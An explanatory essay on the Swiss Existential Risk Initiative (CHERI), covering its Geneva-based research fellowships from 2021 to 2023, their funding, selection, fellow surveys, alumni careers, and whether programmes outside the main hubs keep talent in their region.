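# Running existential-risk research programmes outside the major hubs: the case of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI)

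## What was CHERI, and how did its fellowships work?

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, or CHERI (CH is Switzerland's country code), ran summer research fellowships from Switzerland in 2021, 2022 and 2023. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. CHERI mostly used the wider term "global catastrophic risk" (GCR), which also covers disasters that would do severe harm worldwide but that civilisation could recover from. In this field, a research fellowship is a paid programme lasting several weeks in which students or other early-career people do a research project, usually with a mentor.

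Most such programmes grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The movement supplied much of the staff and most of the funding. Its work on existential risk is concentrated in a few places that people in the field call hubs, chiefly Oxford, Cambridge, London and Berkeley, where many of the organisations, researchers and funders are based. Switzerland had good universities and an active effective altruism scene but was not a hub, so it is a fair place to ask whether a fellowship outside the hubs produces researchers who stay and build something locally or just prepares people to leave.

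### From a Geneva student programme to a national initiative

CHERI began as a plan for a six-week summer programme on global catastrophic risks, for up to ten students in Switzerland. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement, listed $34,064 for the programme in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report. The recipient was Naomi Nederlof of Effective Altruism Geneva. Ozzie Gooen, who wrote up the grant, thought it fairly safe in some ways, because the Geneva group had a good record with events, and fairly risky in others, because nobody had run this programme before. By July the fund was making a further grant to Effective Altruism Switzerland, the national organisation, and treating CHERI as that organisation's project.

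Nederlof became CHERI's director. Tobias Häberli, who posted the 2023 call for applications, was its programme director. Pivotal Research (2024), the organisation that CHERI became, lists both titles.

CHERI's stated purpose in 2021 was "to foster engagement from students, researchers and professors", according to its website as quoted in the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* entry. This engagement was meant to lead to useful work on reducing global catastrophic risks, which CHERI would support by offering skills, knowledge and a network. Effective Altruism Switzerland's *Goals* (2021) adds that similar initiatives already existed in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that Swiss universities were strong and had some interested students. It argues that a Swiss counterpart could draw on them and help coordinate work on these risks within the country.

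Two years later, the national part of that aim was much less prominent. In its call for the last Swiss edition, CHERI (2023) offered applicants mentoring, contacts, a stronger research portfolio and a chance to test whether research suited them. Fellows could use these benefits in any country. The only specifically Swiss element left was Geneva, with its policy organisations.

### Three summers, three formats

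The three editions differed more than the common name suggests.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks (planned) | Eight weeks, 4 July to 28 August | Eight weeks, 3 July to 27 August |
| Places | Up to ten planned, then funding for four more | 21 fellows | No number in the call |
| Who it was for | Students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad; later, it seems, others in Europe | Students, recruited through Swiss university newsletters and effective altruism channels | Bachelor's, master's and PhD students in any discipline, including those starting or graduating that year |
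| Time in person | A retreat | First week and closing weekend, with optional co-working events | The whole programme, in Geneva |
| Stipend | Paid, partly from the $34,064 grant | CHF 6,000, plus travel and accommodation for the in-person event | $5,500, plus free accommodation and help with travel |

Nederlof had planned the programme around Swiss students, but the first edition widened, partly by chance. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on existential risk, had cancelled its own summer programme that year, and other programmes had more good applicants than places. Some of them referred students to CHERI, which therefore took in some of the hubs' overflow in its first summer.

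The 2022 edition was the least tied to any place. Fellows met for the opening week, from 4 to 8 July, and again for the weekend of 26 to 28 August. In between, they could work from anywhere, although CHERI ran two optional co-working events and a small group of fellows organised a stay together. At the Cambridge initiative that summer, by contrast, fellows lived in one college and worked in one office for ten weeks. If a regional programme is valuable partly because it gets people used to working in the region, CHERI's 2022 format gave fellows little time for that.

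That changed in 2023, when fellows had to spend July and August in Geneva and do research full-time. CHERI gave them desks in a shared office at a policy hub, access to the United Nations library, and talks and workshops by researchers from around Europe. This edition made the most use of its location. CHERI had close connections with policy organisations in the city, so it was especially keen on people who wanted to study governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might reduce catastrophic risks. It welcomed more technical projects too.

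The fellowship was also open to people with no Swiss connection. Applicants needed a current, new or just-finished course of study and two free months, and CHERI offered to help with short-stay Schengen visas. By then, "Swiss" described the fellowship's location more than its fellows. This affects how to interpret any later count of alumni working in Switzerland, since a fellow who came from abroad for eight weeks and then went home has not left the region in the same sense as a Zurich graduate who moves to Oxford.

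Besides running its own fellowship, CHERI was the partner organisation for a separate programme of 10 to 12 weeks in summer 2022. PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* advertised the programme to researchers in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and linguistics. Those fellows worked on AI safety from the perspective of their own disciplines.

### Choosing fellows and matching them with mentors

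In 2022, applicants first submitted either a one-page project proposal or five questions they might want to research. Those who got through had an interview and filled in a survey about the quality of their reasoning, which included a short essay. CHERI filled its 21 places from about 80 applications.

Nederlof later explained that CHERI's team had chosen some applicants partly because they knew less about existential risk or effective altruism. Most of these had heard of the programme through university newsletters. Her reasoning was about counterfactual effect, or what the programme changes compared with what would have happened without it. Someone already committed to the field would quite likely find a place in a similar programme, so an offer from CHERI changes less for them. She described the newcomers as possible high-risk, high-reward applicants, since they may well drop the subject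 after the summer, but the programme can claim more of the credit if they stay. This approach seems especially sensible for a regional programme, because a Swiss university newsletter reaches people who would not see a post on an effective altruism forum.

For 2023, CHERI shortened the first stage to a few tasks, which it expected to take 60 to 90 minutes. Applicants who passed had a 20-minute interview in the week of 24 April, and CHERI planned to send decisions by 28 April, less than two weeks after the deadline. Students with competing summer offers could ask for an earlier decision. In its call for applications, CHERI also urged people who were unsure of themselves to apply.

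In 2022, the CHERI team matched students with mentors itself, based on the students' preferences and the researchers it knew, so the matching depended heavily on the team's own network. Gooen had noted before the first edition that the programme still needed more advisers. Mentors could work remotely. One 2021 fellow, who wrote a research agenda on the moral philosophy of building AI systems that share human values, had weekly video calls with an assigned mentor. The fellow had done a few dozen hours of background reading beforehand and found the calls and written feedback very valuable.

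### What the fellows wrote

Fellows published at least some of their work on the EA Forum. The forum's *Pivotal Research* page lists four posts from August and September 2021 alone. Users tag posts by hand, so the page may well omit some.

Economics students who spent part of their internships at CHERI and at the Stanford initiative wrote *How can economists best contribute to pandemic prevention* (2021). They wanted to know whether pandemic preparedness was a good field for people with their training. COVID-19 had prompted many economic papers on disease, so the field might have become crowded. They searched a citation database and judged that only about one in three of the recent papers was even somewhat relevant to preparing for pandemics, and that very few mentioned future pandemics in their abstracts. They first guessed that 10 to 50 economists would be working actively on preparedness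 in five years, but later raised this to around 100 because they had come to think the subject had a good chance of becoming a small established sub-field.

Much of the rest of the post lists research questions, including how to weigh the costs and benefits of biological research that someone could misuse, whether trade data can help predict which regions an outbreak will reach first, and whether insurance could release money early, when an epidemic is still small and each day matters. The students openly said that they knew little about how pandemics work and that their estimates were rough. The post is best read as a guide to research topics for other economics students, and it is a fairly good one for two months' work by people at that stage.

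In another, more formal project from 2021, a fellow studied how ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds compared with known ones, should affect the choice between reducing existential risk and funding some nearer good cause. The model scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected values across every set of probabilities the person considers possible. The weight on the worst value, α, measures the person's pessimism. For example, the nearer cause might be worth 1 and a good long-term future 100.

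- If the work on existential risk is sure to succeed but may be unnecessary, choosing it guarantees 100. Choosing the nearer cause yields 101 if the future was safe anyway and only 1 if it was not. The cautious person works on existential risk.
- If the work is certainly necessary but may fail, it yields 100 or 0, while the nearer cause yields a sure 1. Now the cautious person prefers the nearer cause.

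The fellow found the second case more realistic and concluded that ambiguity aversion would then count against work on existential risk. The same attitude can therefore favour or discourage such work, depending on what one is unsure of. With these payoffs, however, only a very pessimistic person would decide against existential-risk work in the second case. If that person treats every probability of success from 0 to 1 as possible, the risky option scores 100(1 − α), which falls below 1 only when α is above 0.99. The numbers were only illustrations, and the fellow then derived more general conditions.

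*Risks from bad space governance* (Muehlhaeuser, 2023), which came out of the 2022 edition, classifies the harms that could follow if humanity expands into space under bad rules or none. It separates dangers of the next few centuries from those of the very long run. In the next few centuries, a country with a weak military on Earth might invest in space to overtake its rivals, and technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The long-run dangers include permanent military stand-offs between distant settlements, irreversible acts such as releasing self-replicating probes, and suffering among animals or digital minds on a scale that would be impossible on Earth. Muehlhaeuser warned that the categories overlap and might not last, as the field was so young.

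Muehlhaeuser spent a good part of the summer on a research agenda for another group, the Space Futures Initiative, with Joseph Levin as mentor. Muehlhaeuser had meant the typology to open a longer series, but decided not to continue that work and released the drafts as they stood, about a year after the fellowship. Another 2022 fellow, Lankhof (2023), took up a related question in *Security Among The Stars*, going through the widely accepted existential risks to estimate how far settlements beyond Earth would change humanity's vulnerability to each. Lankhof concluded that space settlement could make extinction less likely at a manageable cost, if done well.

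Eight weeks is very little time to produce original research, and Gooen had expected as much. In his view, summer projects like these often have little direct use but hint at what the researchers may do later, which would make the posts less important than the careers that followed.

### Who paid

The money came from funders close to effective altruism. After the first $34,064, the Long-Term Future Fund gave a further $11,094 to cover stipends, work hours and retreat costs for the four extra students whom other programmes had referred (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). CHERI had told these students that it could take them but might not be able to pay them, and Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, thought a cohort with both paid and unpaid members could become unhealthy. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder in the same field, recommended two grants totalling $286,500 for CHERI's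 summer fellowship.

These sums give only a rough cost per person. The first 2021 grant comes to about $3,400 for each of ten planned students, and the second to about $2,800 for each of the four extra students. For 2022, 21 stipends of CHF 6,000 total CHF 126,000, roughly the same in dollars at the time. This is a minimum, since it excludes the organisers' salaries, travel and accommodation, and mentors' time. The 2023 format must have cost more per fellow, since CHERI housed fellows in Geneva for eight weeks on top of paying a similar stipend.

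In April 2024 CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research and announced that its next fellowship would be in London. It said the rest of the organisation was not moving.

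## How could a fellowship outside the hubs grow regional talent?

The argument that a fellowship like CHERI's can build up a region has four steps:

1. A local programme reaches capable people whom the programmes in the hubs miss.
2. Some of them take up work on existential risk because of it.
3. During the programme, they get to know people and organisations in the region.
4. Some of them stay, so the region has more mentors, colleagues and perhaps employers to offer the next cohort.

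CHERI does not seem to have made this whole argument in public. Nederlof defended the first two steps when she explained how her team chose fellows. The third is close to Effective Altruism Switzerland's hope in 2021 that CHERI would help coordinate work within the country. CHERI's own statement of purpose, as quoted on the EA Forum, does not mention keeping fellows in Switzerland. The clearest support for the last step comes from a programme in Cape Town. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a fundraising page on Manifund, lists turning the city into a global hub among the organisers' goals.

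### Whom do the hubs miss?

When Ozzie Gooen wrote up CHERI's first grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, he was unsure how many promising students at Swiss universities would not attend a similar summer programme elsewhere. The Stanford initiative and other centres already ran such programmes and accepted applicants from all over the world. If CHERI's best applicants could all have gone to Stanford, CHERI would mostly be moving people from one programme to another.

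Gooen was more optimistic because he thought there were too few places. He had the impression that an earlier summer programme at the Future of Humanity Institute had been quite good but too small, and he expected much the same of Stanford's. If places are short, an extra programme is useful even if it recruits from the same pool. But this is a reason to create more places anywhere, including in Oxford, and it does little to show that they should be in Switzerland.

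Nederlof's policy of picking some newcomers is a better answer to his doubt. Most of them were recruited through Swiss university newsletters. CHERI's other advertising in 2022 went through effective altruism Slack groups, personal messages and a conference of the Stanford initiative, where most people could just as easily have heard about the hub programmes. Many of the newsletter readers probably had not heard of those programmes, and so would not have attended them. A London programme could also ask ETH Zurich to circulate an advert, but this is presumably easier for a Swiss organisation.

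Hub programmes also miss people who know about the field but cannot leave home for months. This is the main argument of *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, a report by the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) on its part-time course in Australia. The course teaches programmers the technical side of AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from doing serious harm. TARA's organisers think jobs, studies and families keep many skilled engineers out of full-time fellowships overseas.

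The first course started in March 2025, only about seven weeks after it was announced. Even so, 46 people applied in Sydney and Melbourne, 21 got places and 19 finished. On average, those who finished estimated that they would have had about a 42% chance of completing the same curriculum alone. This is some evidence that the course made a difference, although finishing a course is a much smaller step than taking up a career, and people who have just finished a course they liked may underrate what they could have done without it.

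### Do people leave Switzerland?

Gooen also wrote that the Geneva group had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. These people typically left Geneva, largely because the organisations working on such questions were elsewhere. Geneva was therefore already losing researchers before CHERI ran its first programme.

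He did not treat this as a reason to refuse the grant, and thought it could be "terrific" if other places with strong effective altruism scenes copied the programme. This makes sense if the aim is to have more researchers in the world, since someone who moves from Geneva to Oxford still adds to the total.

The national organisation, also called EA Switzerland, described almost the opposite problem in its strategy for 2024. It said that people who settle in Switzerland seem reluctant to leave, mainly because of financial stability and the high standard of living, and it worried that they stay but do something else. Google, Meta, IBM and various finance companies offer salaries that are very attractive to engineers from the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, and EA Switzerland saw a similar pull on people in social science and policy. It admitted that there were too few local projects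 to offer them instead.

The evidence for low emigration is weaker than it looks. EA Switzerland quotes the 2022 EA Survey, in which almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as were born there. But that ratio is possible even if many Swiss-born people leave, as long as enough others move in. EA Switzerland also estimates that at least 80% of its community is international. Suppose 100 respondents were born in Switzerland and 200 live there now. If 80% of the 200 came from abroad, only 40 are Swiss-born, so 60 of the original 100 have left. This calculation is rough because the survey and the estimate cover different groups, and "international" may not mean "born abroad". Still, the two figures are at least as consistent with many Swiss-born members leaving and many foreigners arriving as with few people leaving.

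Gooen and EA Switzerland may have had different people in mind. Gooen wrote about people who wanted to do research in the field and went where they could do it. EA Switzerland's community consists mainly of professionals, many of whom moved to Switzerland and have good jobs there. CHERI's fellows were students, who had less to keep them in the country than a Google engineer with a family in Zurich.

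The researcher who leaves for Oxford and the engineer who stays at Google might both have taken a suitable job in the field in Switzerland, if there had been one. If EA Switzerland is right, it is harder to create existential-risk work that people would choose over a well-paid local job than to persuade them to stay in the country.

A fellowship pays people for only about two months, which Pivotal Research (2024) later gave as one reason why fellowships alone keep few people in a place. Permanent jobs are particularly expensive to create in Switzerland. EA Switzerland pointed out that high living costs make local projects more expensive. Residents also need higher salaries, which makes it harder for them to work remotely for foreign organisations. But the country's wealth could help, because people with savings can afford to leave a safe job or fund a new project. EA Switzerland also saw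 room for a local network of donors, though it suspected that Swiss culture values security so much that people take fewer risks than they could afford.

### What Geneva adds for governance research

Within Switzerland, the lack of jobs may be least severe in Geneva, at least for people who study governance. Gooen noted that the city is one of the two main United Nations centres and that much of the effective altruism work there was oriented towards the UN. The Geneva group also had links to the Simon Institute, which works on how international institutions deal with long-term risks.

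Much of the world's formal cooperation on catastrophic risks takes place in Geneva. The World Health Organization has its headquarters there, and the countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, meet there. Fellows who want to know why governments have never agreed on inspections under that treaty can read the documents anywhere, but in Geneva they may also be able to ask a diplomat who attended the negotiations. CHERI's contacts with policy organisations made such conversations more likely in 2023.

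Geneva may be becoming more important for AI as well. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* lists African representation at an international AI governance summit in Geneva in 2027 as one of the group's aims. International organisations matter more for keeping researchers, though, because they are also employers, while a summit mostly brings people in for a few days. A former fellow who joins the World Health Organization to work on pandemic preparedness has stayed in both the region and the field, even if the employer has no connection with effective altruism.

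None of this helps much with technical research. Someone who studies how a neural network represents information needs computing power and knowledgeable colleagues, and gains little from a UN library. The regional case for CHERI was therefore much stronger for its governance fellows than for its technical fellows.

### Growing talent and keeping it: an example

Invented numbers help to separate two things a regional programme might achieve. Suppose a programme takes 20 local fellows, 4 of whom would have entered the field without it, all of them abroad. The table compares this baseline with three possible results.

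| Invented outcome for 20 local fellows | Enter the field | Work in the region | Gain to the field | Gain to the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Programme recruits, and some stay | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Programme recruits, but all leave | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Programme recruits nobody new, but some stay | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If 8 fellows enter the field and 3 of them stay in the region, the field gains 4 people and the region gains 3. (These gains overlap, so the total is not 7.) If all 8 leave the region, the field still gains 4 people, but the region gains none. In the last row, the field gains nobody, but the region gains 3 researchers because the programme gives 3 of the 4 who would have gone abroad a reason to stay.

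Claims to have grown talent and to have kept it therefore need different evidence. Field retention, the share of alumni who later work on these risks anywhere, is 8 out of 20, or 40%, in both cases where the programme recruits new people. It does not measure where they live, and it overstates the programme's effect, since half of the 8 would have entered the field without the programme. Regional retention, the share who later work on these risks in the programme's own region, is 15% when 3 stay and zero when all leave. To show that it has grown talent, a programme needs a believable estimate of how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Showing that it has kept talent requires knowing where its alumni work and, ideally, where they would have worked otherwise.

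A count of residents leaves out what people do for a region after they leave it. Ryan Kidd did a PhD in physics at the University of Queensland and now helps run MATS, a large AI safety research programme based in Berkeley. In the table he would count as a loss to Australia, but he funded TARA's first course, which 19 people in Australia finished.

A graduate who stays in the region can help provide the next cohort's training. Zac Broeren, a student in Sydney, completed that first course and is now TARA's technical programme manager. One case cannot show how often this happens.

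### Regional programmes in 2025 and 2026

Several newer programmes outside the hubs have selected applicants by region more deliberately than CHERI did in its last year. They cover only AI safety, a narrower scope than CHERI's, but they face the same question of who attends and whether those people stay in the region.

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship ran its third edition from January to March 2026, with seven weeks in person and three weeks of support afterwards. It accepted people from abroad, but its terms strongly favoured those who already lived nearby. It provided no stipend, accommodation or help with visas. The organisers said they would consider refunding flights for top candidates, but only up to the cost of a flight within Australia and New Zealand. They also set a significantly higher bar for international applicants.

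The timetable had a similar effect. Only Saturdays were compulsory, and most fellows were expected to spend five to ten hours a week on a project, so someone living in Sydney could take part while working a job. Someone from Europe would have had to pay for about two months in an expensive city to attend one required day a week.

The first in-person edition had five fellows, three of whom now work in AI safety. A fourth co-founded an existential risk organisation that still exists, although he has since left it. The organisers warn that these outcomes do not measure counterfactual impact, and they do not say where the alumni work.

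According to the *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, the organisers would have been most excited by a project in which two people thought hard about how to improve the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand, and preferably organised something as a result. Wanting fellows to build something locally goes further than hoping that those who happen to stay will be useful to the next cohort.

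TARA has a stricter rule: participants must be in one of its cities because they have to attend in person every Saturday for 14 weeks. For the March to June 2026 round, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* listed 12 possible cities, including Auckland, Manila, Tokyo and Bangalore, with the choice depending on the number and strength of applicants.

Teaching assistants can work remotely, so a city needs a room and enough good applicants but no resident expert. This design is sensible for places with few researchers. It is also cheap. The first course cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, excluding the organisers' time, which they volunteered or covered with other grants.

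A year later, 9 of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role, which is almost half of all 19 graduates even if none of the other four had. But this figure measures whether graduates stay in the field, and again includes people who would have entered it anyway. TARA also describes itself as preparation for more advanced programmes such as MATS in Berkeley and LASR in London. A course designed for people who cannot relocate may therefore lead some of them to relocate once they have a good enough offer.

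The Cape Town programme, which ran from January to April 2026, was a fellowship in cooperative AI, a field that includes research on how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. According to an AI-written listing, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, at least 30% of fellows had to be from South Africa, and the other places were open to international applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the programme accepted around one in 100 applicants and that its 10 fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Switzerland.

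Its organisers stressed the regional argument more than CHERI had. On Manifund, they wrote that South African universities had a growing demand for AI safety researchers, that African researchers needed a way into the field, and that Cape Town could be a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs. They also wanted to help researchers whom strict visa rules kept out of those hubs. The programme cost about $20,500 per fellow, far more than TARA, but it paid stipends and housed people for three months.

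The fellowship also had a possible local employer in the University of Cape Town's African AI safety hub, where the listing mentions opportunities for continuing posts. The university and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched the hub in September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. If those posts materialise, fellows may be able to stay in the region without leaving the field, an option EA Switzerland found very difficult to offer. The fellowship ended only in April 2026, so it is too early to judge how many will stay.

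A fellowship held outside the hubs can still recruit from anywhere. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* advertised a residential programme from September to December 2026 that paid for housing and travel to Singapore, and stated no preference for applicants from the region. PIBBSS (2026) is running a fellowship in Cape Town until February 2027. It was open to applicants from every country and pays for a return flight. CHERI's 2023 edition offered free accommodation and help with visas, which made it more like these two than like the programmes in Sydney or Melbourne.

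## What do the surveys and career records show?

In summer 2022, CHERI and its counterparts at Stanford and Cambridge gave their fellows the same questionnaires. The survey seems to be the only source that compares CHERI's fellows with those of similar programmes. It began with a conversation between Nederlof and L Rudolf L, who wrote up the results on the EA Forum that September. L Rudolf L had been involved with the Cambridge initiative for a year and had helped design its application process, but did not run the fellowship day to day.

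Fellows received questionnaires at the start, middle and end of their programmes. Of the 78 fellows in the three programmes, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last, but only 20 completed all three questionnaires. To stay anonymous, they signed with a code based on personal details, which they had to reproduce each time. L Rudolf L could link only 25 of the 50 final questionnaires to a first one. If CHERI's fellows responded at about the same rate as the others, about seven of those 25 were from CHERI, so any finding about how CHERI's fellows changed over the summer rests on very few people. Fellows named their programme only in the last questionnaire, so comparisons between programmes leave out anyone who had lost interest by then.

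### Was CHERI less selective?

| 2022 programme | CHERI | Stanford | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 80 | about 325 | about 650 |
| Fellows | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| Share accepted | 26% | 10% | 4% |

CHERI accepted about one applicant in four and Cambridge one in 27. An acceptance rate depends heavily on how many people hear about a programme and apply, so this difference doesn't show that CHERI's fellows were weaker. Cambridge spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook adverts. If 500 of its applicants never had a realistic chance, its acceptance rate without them would have been 16%, with the same 24 fellows.

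But a small pool of candidates limits what a programme can select for. CHERI could not have required both strong research skills and a firm commitment to the field as easily as Cambridge could.

### Did the summer change fellows' career plans?

At the start and end of their programmes, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise, perhaps partly because it had little room to. L Rudolf L concluded that the programmes, with the possible exception of CHERI, generally did little to change fellows' commitment to such a career.

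CHERI's fellows gave estimates about one standard deviation lower than those of fellows in the other programmes. Their estimates also changed more. Four lowered theirs markedly, while another had the largest increase in any of the programmes.

One explanation is that CHERI deliberately chose some newcomers. Their lower starting point left more room for a large increase but less room for a fall, so it cannot explain the four falls. Explaining those requires assuming that newcomers' plans were also less settled, which is plausible. Some of the falls may even have been useful, because a student who learns in eight weeks that this work does not suit them avoids spending much longer on it, although the field gains nobody.

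The other explanation is weaker selection combined with noisy answers. L Rudolf L suggested that CHERI might have needed a larger pool to find committed applicants, or might have been in touch with less committed parts of the effective altruism movement. Someone new to the field can also do little more than guess at their chance of spending five years in it, so an answer of 0.7 in July and 0.4 in August may reflect two rough guesses more than a change of plan.

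Nederlof's account makes it likely that the lower starting point was at least partly deliberate. The survey is therefore decent evidence that CHERI reached less committed people, but very weak evidence that it made them more committed, since the known large changes include four falls and only one rise.

The organiser of a University of Chicago fellowship on existential risk reported a much clearer change that summer. That programme advertised only to the university's students, and about two thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Among those who had not known about existential risk, the organiser saw a "dramatic increase" in how important they considered the work and how familiar they felt with it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not said at the start.

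This supports the idea of recruiting locally, but the organiser gave no figures for the changes and used a different questionnaire. People who have never heard of a subject will almost certainly feel more familiar with it after a summer's research. They can also become convinced that a problem is important without wanting to spend five years on it, so Chicago's results do not necessarily conflict with CHERI's.

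### What would the fellows have done otherwise?

In the first questionnaire, fellows described what they would have done without a place on the programme. Their most common answers were an internship outside the field, independent research or study, nothing related to their careers, and a job in effective altruism unrelated to existential risk. A similar fellowship was not among the most common answers. Several of those who would have worked independently mentioned grants that might have supported them.

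Most fellows do not seem to have had a similar offer to fall back on, which partly answers Ozzie Gooen's doubt about whether a Swiss programme would just take people from similar ones. But the survey responses combine all three programmes and cover only one summer. Someone who already saw an 80% chance of a career in the field would probably have tried again the next year, so the fellowship may have changed their summer a good deal but their career only a little, perhaps by starting it sooner.

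Fellows also listed the careers they were considering. Research was the most common, and many planned to do a PhD. This matters in a region with few specialised employers, because a PhD student in Zurich or Lausanne can work on a relevant topic for several years, paid by a university. L Rudolf L did not ask again at the end of the fellowship, so it is unknown whether it made anyone more or less likely to take this route.

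### Research skills and mentors

Fellows rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of at least a year, with a mentor but based mostly on their own ideas. The average hardly changed. Many were comfortable at the start and became slightly more so, while a few became much less comfortable.

At the end of the programme, fellows rated how much it had improved their research skills, on a scale where 5 meant as much improvement as an academic internship of similar length. The average rating was 5.7. They named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the programme, along with networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs.

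One reader found it odd that fellows who believed they had learned so much were no more comfortable with research. L Rudolf L offered two explanations: the fellows may have improved while discovering how hard research is, or they may have wanted to believe they had improved. Mentors' ratings could help decide between these, but the survey had none.

In all three programmes, fellows' comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation or running a conference, rose more than their comfort with research. L Rudolf L thought that young people might grow more confident about everything as they gain experience. If the change was real, it would be particularly useful in Switzerland, where people who want a job in the field may have to create one.

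CHERI's mentors scored slightly lower than the others for both usefulness and friendliness, and their ratings varied a lot. A new organisation outside the hubs probably knows fewer suitable mentors, but the gap was small. The usefulness scale was also badly labelled, since a score of 1 meant only "not very useful", and some fellows may have taken that more literally than others.

Three CHERI fellows estimated they had lost between 30 and 100 hours to organisational issues, out of about 320 in eight full-time weeks. One Cambridge fellow estimated a loss of 200 hours, so such complaints were not limited to the programme outside the hubs. L Rudolf L suspected that some people had misunderstood this question too.

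### How much time together is enough?

The clearest differences in the survey were between fellows who worked entirely remotely and those who attended partly or fully in person. On average, remote fellows left with about four other participants they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction or advice on an application, compared with about ten for the others. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with about two participants, while the others expected to stay in touch with about five. Remote fellows also felt much less part of a community.

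CHERI wanted to find out whether a partly in-person programme could offer most of the benefits of a fully in-person one. It apparently could for contacts and belonging, but fully in-person fellows enjoyed their programmes more, by about one point out of ten.

CHERI's opening week and closing weekend took up eight of the programme's 56 days. If eight days are enough for most of the friendships to form, a small organisation with little local office space can rent a venue for that time and spend the rest of its budget on stipends or mentors. However, nearly all CHERI fellows attended partly in person and nearly all Cambridge fellows fully in person, while Stanford had a mixture. Some of the apparent effect of meeting in person may therefore come from other differences between the programmes.

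These were also contacts with other fellows, who might live anywhere. Ten friends across Europe can help someone find a job in London as easily as in Geneva. The survey did not cover whether fellows had also met people who worked in the region.

### Where do alumni go?

*Where do AI safety fellows go* (Clay, 2026) is the largest study of what fellows do later. Clay collected profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, mostly research programmes. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. The share was slightly higher, at 25%, among the 67 people from Pivotal, of whom eight had done another fellowship before Pivotal and ten afterwards.

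Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of all fellows went on to another fellowship. Several readers were less concerned, and one pointed out that some people need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers while others need three. For a regional programme, a second fellowship may also be when people move away, since most well-known fellowships are in the hubs.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but made it quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgement, and called it directional. The profiles also included current participants. Pivotal now funds some fellows for up to six more months, so someone working in the field soon after a fellowship has not necessarily found a job.

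The sample is a bigger problem, because Clay found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that these were between a third and a half of all alumni. If they were a third, and 80% of them still worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be from 27% (if everyone missing had left the field) to 93% (if none of them had). Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left are probably less inclined to mention an AI safety fellowship, which would make the 80% too high. One reader noted that MATS had reported 446 alumni, while Clay had found 218.

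It is unclear how many of the 67 Pivotal profiles belong to people from CHERI's Swiss years. Some may, because Pivotal counts the Swiss editions as its own, calling the 2024 London programme its fourth. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, counted 129 alumni across seven cohorts. About 35 of these would be from 2021 and 2022 if CHERI filled all its places in the first year. But Clay gave no breakdown by year, and a search for "Pivotal" could easily miss people who still list the fellowship under its old name.

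Even with a complete list of CHERI's alumni, the share still working in AI safety would be a poor measure of the programme's success, because its fellows also worked on pandemics and space governance. A former fellow who now plans for epidemics at a health ministry would be counted as having left the field. Pivotal's more recent results are a poor substitute for data on CHERI's alumni, because Pivotal now accepts only around 3% of applicants.

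Neither Clay nor the joint survey measured how many participants stayed in the region. Clay published no figures on where alumni live. A fellow who expected to spend five years at an Oxford institute could have given L Rudolf L the same probability as one who hoped to spend them in Geneva.

Clay called the share of people who would have entered the field anyway the "Golden Egg" and invited others to work on it. Months later, Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, wrote that as far as she could tell nobody had done so. Researchers could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and ask both groups where they live. CHERI could try this because it turned down about 59 people in 2022, but the groups would be so small that only a large effect could be distinguished from chance. If 8 of its 21 fellows now worked in the field, compared with 4 of the 21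 best rejected applicants, the difference could easily be chance.

### Individual careers

CHERI does not seem to have published a count of where its alumni live or work. While hiring for the 2024 fellowship, Pivotal Research wrote that its previous fellows, all from the Swiss editions, had gone on to do "high-impact work", including AI governance research and policy work inside governments. It gave no numbers or places.

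Häberli and colleagues named many more destinations in 2026, including the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind and PhD programmes at Oxford and Stanford. The only institution based in Switzerland was EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. They did not say which cohort the EPFL student came from, so the student could have stayed in Switzerland after CHERI or moved there after a fellowship in London. The list was part of an advert for the next cohort, so it was more likely to include impressive employers than typical ones.

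According to *Tao Burga*, a profile by the AI policy institute IAPS, Burga studied at Brown University in the United States and did research at Pivotal on ways to improve institutional decision-making. A user called Tao posted on that subject on the EA Forum in November 2022, so Burga was probably a fellow in CHERI's second edition. He later became a fellow at IAPS and then at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, where he works on AI policy and export controls.

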